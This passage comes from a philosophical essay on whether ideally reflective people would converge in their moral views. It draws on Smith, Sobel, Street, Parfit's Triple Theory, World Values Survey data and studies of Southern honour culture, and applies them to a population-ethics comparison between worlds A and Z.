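The philosopher Michael Smith took the last option in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it. To be fully rational, she must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes making her desires coherent and unified. Two people could meet these conditions and still want different things because they started with different desires. Smith thought that their desires would then be arbitrary, and that arbitrary desires can't justify anything. He therefore added that there are reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires.

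Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why agreement among actual people would not be enough. Suppose everyone who exists wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They agree only because of who happens to exist, and if everyone had wanted something else, the moral facts would have been different. For morality to be objective in Smith's sense, every possible fully rational agent must converge, so aliens who would not converge are a problem even if they don't exist. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, adds that if agreement among actual humans were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

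Sobel also thinks the requirement is far too strong. It implies that if fully rational agents didn't converge, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her. Smith answered the ice cream example by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so that a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar.

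But people don't treat all their preferences this way. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it, whereas he doesn't want to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Sobel calls the second kind of preference an ideal. Fully rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and have the same ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing fashionably.

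One fully rational dissenter would be enough to defeat the requirement. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed a successful criminal who doesn't care about his victims and need not be making any mistake. Smith replied in 1994 that such a person is intellectually arrogant. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate.

Smith has since conceded that his argument for convergence failed. He illustrates the failure with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. (Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.) Both are excellent philosophers. Each considers the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and reaches reflective equilibrium, one as a utilitarian and the other as a contractualist.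 At most one of them can have started from good premises. We can't identify him by asking whose premises lead to moral knowledge, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that there is something to know. Smith had tried to disqualify the less rational party for arrogance or groupthink, but he now accepts that he never explained these faults without assuming which conclusions were correct.

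Smith still believes in a kind of necessary convergence, which he now derives from what it is to be an agent. Agents use what they know to act to satisfy their desires, and the best agents do this reliably. Smith argues that to be reliable, they must want everyone to have the abilities that acting requires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) turns these two desires into principles that have to be weighed against each other. One resembles a consequentialist principle, and the other resembles a deontological one, which restricts what people may do even for good ends.

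A critic could ask why a good agent must care about anyone else's agency. Even if the derivation works, its conclusion is much narrower than the convergence Smith defended in 1994. It leaves the content and weight of both principles vague, and he expects societies will have to settle many of the details with rules. All ideal agents might want to help everyone who exists and still disagree about whether to create A or Z.

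### What agreement would be worth as evidence

Suppose now that whether A is better than Z doesn't depend on what anyone favours. Agreement that A is better could still be strong evidence that it is, though agreement can't make it so. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether people formed their views independently.

We can measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. If a witness is three times as likely to favour A when A is better as when it isn't, her verdict for A has a likelihood ratio of 3. If ten independent witnesses all favour A, their combined ratio is 3^10, or 59,049. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against A being better should then put them at about 59 to 1 in favour. But if nine of the witnesses copied the tenth, the ten verdicts count as one, with a ratio of 3, and the odds are still more than 300 to 1 against.

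Verdicts are "independent" here if, given whether A is better, knowing one person's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. People who have never met can fail this test because they share a source of error, just as thermometers from one faulty batch can share a fault even in different cities.

Even a small chance of a shared fault does a lot of damage. Suppose each independent witness would favour A with probability 0.9 if A were better and 0.3 if it weren't, which again gives a ratio of 3. Now add a 1 per cent chance that something unrelated to the truth has made all ten favour A. The probability that they all agree on A is

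- 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9^10, or about 0.355, if A is better
- 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3^10, or about 0.010, if it isn't.

The combined ratio falls from 59,049 to about 35. Adding more witnesses could never raise it above 100, because unanimity would have at least a 1 per cent chance of occurring even if A weren't better.

Reflective people would share many influences. They have a common ancestry, many share a religion or a language, and if they talked during the thousand years, they would also have heard the same arguments. Hearing the same arguments needn't make their agreement worthless. Mathematicians who accept a published proof haven't reached its conclusion independently, but each has had a chance to find a mistake in it.

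The significance of agreement depends on why people come to agree, and agreement is usually more impressive when they started far apart. Sobel uses this point against Smith's earlier claim that the history of moral argument gives grounds for optimism. He says much past agreement came from poor reasoning, persuasive speakers, a shared moral vocabulary, or addressing people who were in no position to object. History would support Smith only if radically different cultures had repeatedly converged for the right reasons.

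### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Natural selection is an influence that all human beings share and that no amount of travel between cultures would remove. People nearly everywhere think that the survival of their children is a reason to act, that they should return favours, and that someone who deliberately harms others deserves to be shunned or punished. Street argues that natural selection explains these patterns, since creatures that saw a threat to their offspring as a reason to do nothing left few descendants. In her view, selection gave us basic tendencies to feel that certain things call for certain responses, rather than finished moral judgments. If those tendencies had been very different, our moral judgments would have been very different too. She grants that the evolutionary details are speculative, and argues only that the outline is secure enough to build on.

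A realist then has to say how these pressures are related to the moral truths she thinks exist independently of us. Suppose she says they are unrelated. Street compares forming moral judgments under such pressures to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck, so most of our moral judgments would probably be false.

The realist could reply that reflection has been steering our values toward the truth, because people have reflected on them for thousands of years. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But we test a value by comparing it with our other values, and evolution shaped those too. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. If she is right, another thousand years of thought would not help a realist who denies any connection between natural selection and the truth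 about value. Everyone might end up favouring A because we all began with the same distorted values and made them consistent.

The realist's other option is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street objects that this is a scientific hypothesis with a better rival. We can explain why parents value their children's survival by pointing out that parents who valued it had more surviving children. Adding that the judgment is true explains nothing further. The rival is therefore simpler, and Street thinks it is also clearer and better explains why people make these judgments and not others.

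Street thinks we should give up realism, not our values. If values depend on our attitudes, it's no surprise that the forces that shaped our attitudes also shaped what is valuable for us. So evolution is mainly a problem for realists who treat agreement as evidence of what is valuable. An idealising subjectivist can accept Street's account of how our values evolved and still regard A as better relative to everyone who favours it on reflection.

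Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Others, including Enoch, offer a third-factor explanation. Suppose that survival is good, other things being equal. Selection made us value survival because creatures that valued it lived longer, so our belief that survival is good would be true even though its truth played no part in selection. Critics object that this explanation assumes a moral claim, when the question was whether we can trust any moral claims. The objection is serious but perhaps not decisive, since we also have to rely on our eyes when we study how eyes evolved.

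*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses another common reply: if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, because evolution shaped our judgments about both. Many people find it much harder to accept that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Street could accept that too, but her conclusion would then be less plausible than it first appeared.

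Even a successful reply might do little to support our agreement about A. The third-factor explanation works best for broad claims, such as that survival is good and pain is bad, which people on both sides of the argument about Z can accept. Correctly ranking populations of billions and trillions did not help our ancestors have more children, so a realist who wants to rely on our agreement about A needs another explanation of how we became good at such comparisons.

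### What agreement would settle in practice

People who all favour A can decide to work towards it even if their agreement doesn't make A better or show that it is better. Even an error theorist could join them. The aliens are an objection to this only if the decision affects them. A living Caligula would not be a counterexample, though people would need to guard against him.

Practical agreement also requires less than shared values, since people can vote for A on different principles. But it matters much more whose agreement we have. Most of the 10 trillion people who would live in Z will never exist if we choose A, so nobody can ask for their consent. And people alive today may not yet hold the view they would reach after a thousand years. Suppose a woman now favours Z but would eventually favour A. It isn't obvious that others may override her because she would eventually agree with them,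 any more than a surgeon may operate on a patient who refuses but would have consented if she had been to medical school.

The drug in the water supply would also produce practical agreement and end the arguments about A and Z. The objection to using it must be that drugging people wrongs them, or that a settlement deserves respect only if people reach it freely, so agreement alone isn't enough.

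Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that factual knowledge of what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If he is right, people could learn from their agreement that one outcome is better than another and still have to decide whether to bring it about.

### If people never agreed

Suppose the thousand years end in a lasting split, with half of humanity favouring A and half Z. A realist can still say that one side is wrong. But Parfit, himself a realist, thought that deep and lasting disagreement would count against his view. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew the same non-normative facts, used the same concepts, understood the relevant arguments and were free from distorting influences. If we had strong reason to think that their beliefs would still conflict deeply, he wrote, it would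 be hard to defend the view that human beings can recognise normative truths by intuition.

The worry arises because Parfit thought that moral truths have no causal effects, so no instrument could detect them and we have to rely on thinking. If careful thinkers under ideal conditions reached opposite conclusions about whether agony matters, careful thought would be an unreliable guide for at least some of them, and we would have no other way to tell which. There might still be a moral truth, but we would have much less reason to believe we can find it.

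Parfit hoped that this wouldn't happen. In a passage from 1984 that Sobel quotes, he observed that majorities have only very recently come to disbelieve openly in God, so ethics without religion is at an early stage. He thought we can't yet predict whether everyone will come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics. Sobel points out that this also weakens the case for optimism. If secular ethics is so new, older agreements that rested on religious authority tell us little about where it will lead.

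Some disagreements would not undermine realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* gives the example of people who disagree only about whether to donate 20 or 30 per cent of their salaries. A dispute about Z is more serious, because it affects which theories of value people can accept. But two camps divided about Z could still agree that pain is bad and that excellent lives are worth having. Parfit claimed that people's normative beliefs would be similar, not identical, so one such dispute might not refute his claim.

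Other realists don't think their view depends on convergence. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has defended moral realism without it. Smith grants that a realist can hold such a view, but not one who shares his reason for being a realist, which is that moral facts must give every agent reasons she could discover by reasoning well. On McGrath's kind of view, some people may still be wrong after unlimited reflection, because someone who starts with false premises can make them consistent without making them true.

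A similar case outside ethics is a man who expects the future to be unlike the past. Whenever one of his predictions fails, he takes this as a sign that the next one will succeed. His beliefs might be perfectly coherent, and we might never argue him out of them, but nobody would conclude that there is no fact about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A realist can likewise say that the ideally coherent Caligula is wrong about torture, even though no argument would move him.

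With the sunrise, though, the rest of us can wait until morning and check, while neither camp in the dispute about Z has anything comparable to wait for. If a member of the A camp says the others are wrong, they can say the same about her, since both camps have reflected for the same thousand years and have the same facts. Unless she can find a mistake in their thinking that isn't also in hers, it is hard to see why she should be much more confident than they are, even if she happens to be right.

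## The case that reflection would bring people together

The lasting split that worried Parfit, with half of humanity favouring A and half Z, may never happen. Philosophers have given four main reasons to expect careful thinkers to agree. Many moral disputes seem to rest on mistakes about facts. Moral views have changed a great deal over the last few centuries, often in the same direction in many countries. Rival ethical theories look more alike as philosophers refine them. And the questions that still divide people may be too hard for the human brain.

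### Mistakes about facts

Two people might disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia because one expects that relatives would press old people to die and the other expects safeguards to prevent this. Both think such pressure would be terrible and that it is good to spare a dying person agony. If they learned what legalisation would do, they might agree.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mention a dispute like this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will agree about what is good and act on it. They add that other moral disagreements may come from "transparent" errors of reasoning, which a person recognises once somebody points them out. This suggests a simple argument for convergence. If most moral disagreement comes from false beliefs about facts or from transparent errors, then well-informed people who reflected for long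 enough would get rid of both, and most of their disagreement would disappear. Michael Smith relied partly on this argument in 1994, and the philosophers Richard Boyd and James Rachels have defended the claim about factual ignorance.

It is hard to judge whether "most" is right, because people's factual and moral beliefs influence each other. Someone who already thinks euthanasia is wrong may be quick to believe that it leads to abuse. We can ask her whether she would still object if the safeguards worked perfectly. If she would, her disagreement with supporters of euthanasia was never mainly about the facts.

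Better information can also create disagreement. Suppose two people oppose euthanasia, one because she fears abuse and the other because he thinks killing is always wrong. If they learn that the safeguards work, she changes her mind and he doesn't, so they now disagree about euthanasia. The argument for convergence therefore also requires that mistakes about facts cause more disagreement than they hide. That is plausible for many political disputes, but it isn't obvious for moral disputes in general.

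The argument is weaker for A and Z, because the example stipulates the relevant facts. Someone who correctly understands the numbers and what a life at 0.2 is like can still wonder whether a larger total makes up for worse lives, and learning more about the two populations won't answer that question.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought this is where ethics differs from science, a contrast Patrick Hassan explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Biologists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about which experiment would settle it. People arguing about ethics use thought experiments and analogies, or try to imagine how others feel, but they don't agree about how much these methods can prove. A defender and a critic of the total view may accept all the same facts and still disagree about whether the recoil from Z is evidence of anything.

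### Slavery, suffrage and other changes of mind

Smith was optimistic about the history of moral argument partly because of the example of slavery. People once disagreed about it as deeply as they disagree about anything today, and moral argument helped to end that dispute. He thought the same had happened with workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. The American philosopher Michael Huemer made the historical case in more detail in 2016. He describes a trend towards liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and resisting unjustified coercion and violence. He says attitudes to war, slavery, torture, execution and colonisation have been moving in this direction for millennia, and much faster in the last two centuries. He thinks people achieved this by overcoming their biases and using reason, much as they do in mathematics.

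Smith and Huemer use this history to support moral realism, but predicting convergence requires only that people's views have moved closer together, that reasoning was a major cause, and that more reasoning would have the same effect.

Hassan grants for the sake of argument that views have moved closer together but, like Sobel, questions the cause. Some of his examples involve no moral argument. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They reported very different movements when alone, but their reports converged when they had to describe what they saw to a group, perhaps because nobody wanted to stand out.

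People have also had practical reasons to adopt others' beliefs. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, and later generations grew up with it. In the tenth century, the Danes' reasons to become Christian included the German threat to their independence and the wealth of the Christians they met. Tastes converge even without pressure. People all over the world now wear the same brands of trainers, and nobody thinks this is the result of reasoning.

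Huemer answers that explanations like these are too local. Fear of standing out might explain why one village changed its mind about slavery, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated pressures had moved so many societies in the same direction on so many issues. The philosopher David Brink similarly argues that when people changed their attitudes toward slavery and similar practices after informed reflection, they almost always went from approval to disapproval.

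Hassan replies that a single cause could produce a broad trend without anyone recognising a moral truth. For example, Friedrich Nietzsche thought that oppressed people created the values of equality and compassion to protect themselves and take revenge on the powerful. Equality might then spread because it makes most people feel safer. Alternatively, norms may survive better when they fit human emotions, as the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues. Hassan doesn't defend either explanation in particular. He thinks the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to defeat the historical argument.

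That seems too strong, since an argument to the best explanation can succeed even if other explanations are possible. But Huemer has to show that his explanation is better than the others, and Nichols thinks there are too many good explanations of where moral norms came from and too little historical evidence to choose between them. Nichols's own explanation is also a weaker objection to convergence than to realism. If human emotions are much the same everywhere, norms that fit them might spread everywhere, whether or not they are true. People would then converge, but not necessarily through reflection.

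MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the trend would continue, even if reasoning played some part in it. They give examples of agreement that followed pressure. In 1890, after a long US government campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a world war. Had China industrialised first, or had the Soviet Union won the Cold War, today's dominant values might be less individualistic or more authoritarian. People in either world could also have looked back and seen steady progress towards their own values.

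The record looks more mixed by a less familiar standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a total utilitarian might regard the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss. The US fertility rate fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. If it hadn't, the country might now have more than a billion people, many of them glad to be alive.

They also note that many groups won better treatment by speaking up for themselves, through protest, strikes and persuasion. Chickens and people who don't exist can't do this, so whatever helped to end slavery may do little to settle a dispute about the possible inhabitants of world Z.

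New moral disputes also replace old ones. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) observes that sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and that chastity lost much of its moral importance in the West. If moral norms develop partly in response to the problems societies face, as he suggests, new problems will raise moral questions that past agreement doesn't cover.

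People today agree about a great deal, including the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any aim. Suppose one person thinks that a good life consists of pleasure, and another that it consists of getting what one wants. Both want a cure for malaria, because sick people have less pleasure and get less of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such agreement will break down once people have as much health and wealth as they can use. The first person might then aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor life. If so, their present agreement shows mainly that both still lack things that almost everyone needs.

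### Forty years of survey answers

Huemer says the trend accelerated in the last fifty years. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined most of that period using the World Values Survey, in which researchers have asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. They used answers given up to 2022 by 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once. For each of 40 questions about values, they scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and measured the spread of the national averages. If countries were converging, the spread would shrink over time.

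On 27 of the 40 questions, it grew. The seven largest increases concerned whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether it is important for children to be obedient. Between the first and last rounds of the survey, the spread of national averages grew by 141 per cent for homosexuality and 61 per cent for euthanasia. Australia and Pakistan moved apart on both of the questions below:

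| | Obedience important in children: first survey | Last survey | Divorce justifiable (0 to 1): first survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 39% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Pakistan | 32% | 49% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

On obedience, the two countries moved in opposite directions. On divorce, both became more accepting, but Australia changed much more.

Given that second pattern, a defender of the historical argument can say that everyone's values are moving towards the same point at different speeds. *Cultures and Persons* reports earlier research which found that values favouring individual freedom over obedience to the group rose in almost every country studied, but fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Perhaps poorer countries will catch up as they grow richer.

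Hong Kong does not fit this reply well. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Hong Kong and Canada. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half even though incomes rose equally. Hong Kong also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, which may have affected values there. More generally, Jackson and Medvedev found that the growing spread came mainly from rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world. They also found that neighbouring countries became more alike, which is what we would expect if people picked up many of their values from those around them.

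The result has limits. The divergence slowed over time, and in a fixed group of 33 countries it did not increase significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. A different set of questions might have given a different answer. And four decades of data can't disprove a trend that is supposed to have lasted for millennia.

The people who answered the survey were also not reflecting in any demanding sense, so we can't tell from their answers where reflection would lead. But the same is true of most people who lived through the abolition of slavery, so this is an equally good reason to be cautious about the history.

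### Parfit's mountain

Parfit thought that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist theories would turn out to agree, even though their defenders have argued for generations. He said in *On What Matters* that these philosophers "are climbing the mountain on different sides", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*.

Parfit combined the three theories in what he called the Triple Theory. It holds that an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by a principle that is "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit*). A principle is optimific if everyone's accepting it would make things go best, judged impartially, which is the test rule consequentialists use. It is uniquely universally willable if it is the only one that everyone could rationally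 choose for everyone to accept, which is Parfit's version of Kant's test. The last condition comes from Scanlon's contractualism.

McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, outline how he gets from the Kantian test to the consequentialist one:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for universal acceptance.
2. A person can rationally choose whatever she has sufficient reason to choose.
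3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose the optimific principles, and nobody has conflicting reasons that decisively outweigh them.
4. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
5. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles.

The third step is surprising, because the optimific principles might be very bad for a particular person or her children. Parfit answers that she is choosing principles for everyone, everywhere and for all time, so the effects on other people are too vast for her own reasons to decisively outweigh them (Hooker 2021, *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*).

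If this works, it is an impressive result, but Parfit had to revise the theories to get it. Kant asked whether a person could will that everyone act on her own maxim, the principle behind what she is about to do. This test has some odd results. For example, it rules out "Give more to charity than the average", because not everyone can do that. Parfit asked instead which principles everyone could rationally choose. He also assumed that people have reasons to choose principles whatever their own wills are like. McNaughton and Rawling object that this gives up the central idea of Kant's theory. They conclude that even if other theories agree with Parfit's version, this is no evidence that a genuinely Kantian theory would agree with them.

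Parfit's change to contractualism bears directly on total utilitarianism. Scanlon allowed people to reject a principle only for its effects on a single individual. In the earlier example, a policy takes 50 units of welfare from one woman to give 0.1 units to each of 1,000 other people. Under Scanlon's restriction, she can object to a principle allowing such policies because none of the others has nearly as much at stake. Parfit argued that the restriction has implausible implications and dropped it, so the 1,000 people can add their small gains together. This brings contractualism closer to consequentialism by removing one of their main disagreements.

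McNaughton and Rawling object that it is no surprise the theories agree if Parfit has modified them to do so. Parfit (2017) acknowledges in *Responses* that Kant's formula needs two revisions, and that it succeeds only because the revised formula supports rule consequentialism. He could add that revising a theory in response to good objections is what reflection involves. That is a fair reply if Kantians and contractualists would accept the objections too. Otherwise, he has shown only that one thoughtful person could bring the three theories together.

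Hooker, a rule consequentialist, finds the agreement unsurprising for another reason. Parfit sought reflective equilibrium, so he favoured versions of each theory that fitted his intuitions about cases, and versions that fit the same intuitions will give similar verdicts. Hooker thinks common-sense morality, and perhaps virtue ethics, belongs with these theories for the same reason. If he is right, the agreement depends on intuitions that the theorists already shared, and people who began with different ones might not reach it. Rule consequentialists also may not recognise Parfit's version of their theory. *Climb every mountain?* (2009) argues that his case fails partly because he misunderstands how the best rules depend on how many people accept them.

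The Triple Theory also doesn't settle the dispute about A and Z. We can't tell which principles would make things go best until we know which outcomes are better. Two people who accept the theory could still disagree about which principles on having children would make things go best, if one prefers A and the other prefers Z.

Total utilitarianism is not one of the three theories, because it requires people to bring about the best outcome rather than follow the best rules. In the last volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit considered a theory closer to it, which requires people to do whatever has the best results but treats acts such as breaking a promise as bad in themselves. That removes some familiar objections, but total utilitarians can't accept it because they think only welfare makes outcomes better or worse. Parfit still ended up preferring rule consequentialism.

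### Problems too hard for human brains

In a passage from *Superintelligence* that MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that the human cortex is badly suited to philosophy, and compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. This could explain why thinkers as good as Parfit and his critics still disagree. If he is right, the slow progress so far is little evidence of what better minds would conclude. Perhaps anyone intelligent enough would find the same answer to the question about Z.

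Population ethics gives this idea some support. A principle for ranking populations has to be checked against an endless range of possible populations, and a person can check only a few. The woman who adopted the average view saw what was wrong with it only after someone showed her the case of the million people in pain. A much more intelligent person might have noticed the problem immediately, and might also find that many of the views people now hold about Z are inconsistent.

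But more than one view would survive. Suppose one person ranks populations by total welfare, while another ranks them by the total welfare of people whose lives are above 50 and considers everyone else only to break ties. The first person prefers Z, and the second prefers A because lives above 50 contain 1 trillion units of welfare in A and none in Z. Both rules can rank any two populations without contradiction.

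With greater intelligence, both people would see what their views imply. The second would see that her rule values one additional life at 51 above any number of additional lives at 49. She may find that hard to accept, but the first person has to accept that Z is better than A. Both could reason perfectly and still disagree about which result is worse. Smith's two imaginary philosophers, the utilitarian and the contractualist, also remained divided, though neither lacked intelligence.

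People might also use greater intelligence to defend what they already believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and will produce arguments no human would have thought of. But they point out that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Someone who had already decided against Z could use a brilliant adviser the same way.

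MacAskill and Moorhouse think very different minds would converge only if something about the world itself led them to the same view. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other. Or the value of a good experience might be part of the experience, so that anyone who had it would be inclined to believe it was good. A realist can reasonably hope for either. But the second would do more to convince people that happiness is good than to show them how to add it up. Someone who had lived for a day as a person in Z and a day as a person in A would know that the first life was slightly good and the second excellent, which both camps already believe.

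## The case that moral differences would remain

If most moral disagreement came from mistakes about facts, people who agreed about the facts of a case would rarely judge it differently. Richard Brandt, who proposed the "cognitive psychotherapy" test for desires, looked for exceptions among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected.

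*As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich, 2012) explains that Brandt tried hard to find a factual belief that would account for this. The Hopi he spoke to didn't think that animals feel no pain, or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. If anything, they thought of animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. Brandt concluded in 1954 that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that ethnography rarely supports such conclusions with confidence. His caution seems right, because people have many beliefs about animals and a visitor asking questions could easily miss the one that explains their attitude.

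### Insults in the American South

Doris and Stich rely more on a case from within one country. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that many white Southerners in the United States have inherited a culture of honour, in which a man who ignores an insult looks weak enough to bully. They traced it to settlers from remote parts of Britain who had lived by herding. Animals are easy to steal, and where the state offers little protection, a reputation for violence helps deter thieves.

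Nisbett and Cohen sent job enquiries to hundreds of employers across the United States. Each letter came from a fictional 27-year-old with a good record except for one crime. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight. The man had announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at the applicant and challenged him to step outside. In the other version, the applicant had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than those from Northern employers. Replies about the theft did not differ by region. One Southern employer wrote that anyone could have ended up in the killer's situation, and invited him to drop in.

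In another experiment, an actor bumped into white male students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol and testosterone, hormones associated with stress and aggression, rose sharply in the Southerners and much less in the Northerners.

Doris and Stich doubt that better information or clearer thinking would end this disagreement. Northerners and Southerners both know that the man in the bar insulted the applicant and is now dead. Southerners don't seem to be making an exception for themselves, since the Southern employers sympathised with a stranger from Michigan. There is also no evidence that Southerners reason worse than Northerners. They might change their minds if they vividly understood how much violence the code of honour causes, but they might also think that honour is worth the violence. Doris and Stich call their conclusion tentative, but they say that anyone who expects Southerners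 to change their minds has to give a reason.

Another example bears more directly on utilitarianism. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) describes unpublished data that Doris and the philosopher Alexandra Plakias cited in 2008. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a town where the authorities don't know who committed a murder, so they frame and punish an innocent man to prevent riots that would kill many people. The Americans tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

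### Judgments that people have not yet examined

Some critics think these studies show less disagreement than they seem to. Southern employers might be more willing to forgive a killing without considering it more acceptable. That could explain the letters, but it fits Nisbett and Cohen's surveys less well, because white Southerners were more likely than Northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts.

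Similarly, the Chinese students may have blamed the townspeople because they too cared about what happened to the innocent man. Both groups might value individual liberty and public peace, and differ only about how to weigh them. But these shared values would not make agreement much more likely, because many disputes about utilitarianism are about how to weigh things that both sides value. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) also criticises explaining moral disagreements away by saying that both sides share the same values.

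*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* treats honour as a set of rules for competing for prestige, rejecting Nisbett and Cohen's theory that it developed as a deterrent. On this account, honour cultures differ from liberal ones even more deeply than Doris and Plakias thought. But honour's principles seem plausible in some settings, and the essay takes this to support pluralism, roughly the view that there is more than one sound set of values. If that is right, two cultures might go on disagreeing without either being simply mistaken.

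Fitzpatrick replies that hardly anyone in these studies had reflected. He uses a psychological model that Stich himself helped develop, in which children unconsciously absorb the norms of the people around them and later apply them automatically, often without being able to say what they are. The resulting judgments are only the starting point for reflective equilibrium, so a realist who expects reflection to bring people together can accept any amount of disagreement among people who haven't reflected.

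This reply answers the evidence against convergence but gives no reason to expect convergence. If disagreement among people who haven't reflected tells us little about where reflection leads, then agreement among them tells us little too. Brian Leiter, an American philosopher, thinks we should look instead at moral philosophers, who have reflected more than most people and still disagree. One difficulty with this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), is that philosophers also disagree about what reflecting well involves.

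For example, many of them regard emotion as a distorting influence, but others think it can help people notice what matters. If the Southern student's anger distorts his judgment, a calmer version of him might agree with the Northerner. If his anger helps him recognise a real wrong, the Northerner may be missing something. We can't say whether their disagreement would survive ideal reflection until we decide which is true, and that is partly a moral question.

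### What rationality requires people to want

We could also ask whether anything about being rational would lead people to want the same things, instead of collecting cases. Sobel considered this question in his criticism of Michael Smith, and began by distinguishing several kinds of agreement. If Ann and Bob both want Ann to have the larger slice of cake, they agree about who should get it, but only Ann wants it for herself. If each of them wants the larger slice for themselves, they want the same kind of thing but disagree about who should get it. Smith's theory required this second kind of agreement, in which each person wants the same sort of thing from her own point of view.

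Agreement can also be more or less detailed. Two people might both want to listen to music, or both want to listen to the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what they would choose. Sobel warns that someone who believes in convergence could answer every example of disagreement by describing what the two sides want more vaguely, until they agree. For instance, everyone arguing about A and Z wants the better population to exist, but they still disagree about which one is better.

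People could even agree about everyone's reasons without sharing any aims. Suppose they all accept that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were fully informed and had thought carefully. Everyone, including Ann and Bob, could then agree that Ann has reason to build a temple on a hill and that Bob has reason to keep the hill bare, and Ann and Bob could still oppose each other.

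Sobel mainly argues that Smith's standards of good deliberation don't specify what people should end up wanting. Even if Smith can treat differences in taste as part of each person's circumstances, personal ideals remain a problem. A woman committed to dressing fashionably, whatever happens, could accept that reason doesn't require this of her or anyone else. For all fully rational people to converge, she would have to either lose this ideal on becoming fully rational or discover that reason required it after all, and neither is easy to believe.

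The dispute about A and Z is more like a conflict between ideals than a difference in taste. Someone who favours A because its people have excellent lives would not usually say that Z would become better if she came to like it. So we can't remove the conflict by treating her preference as one of her circumstances. But Sobel's argument shows only that rational people need not agree. Humans might still agree because their minds are alike, just as nearly all dislike the smell of rotting meat though logic doesn't require them to.

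### Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

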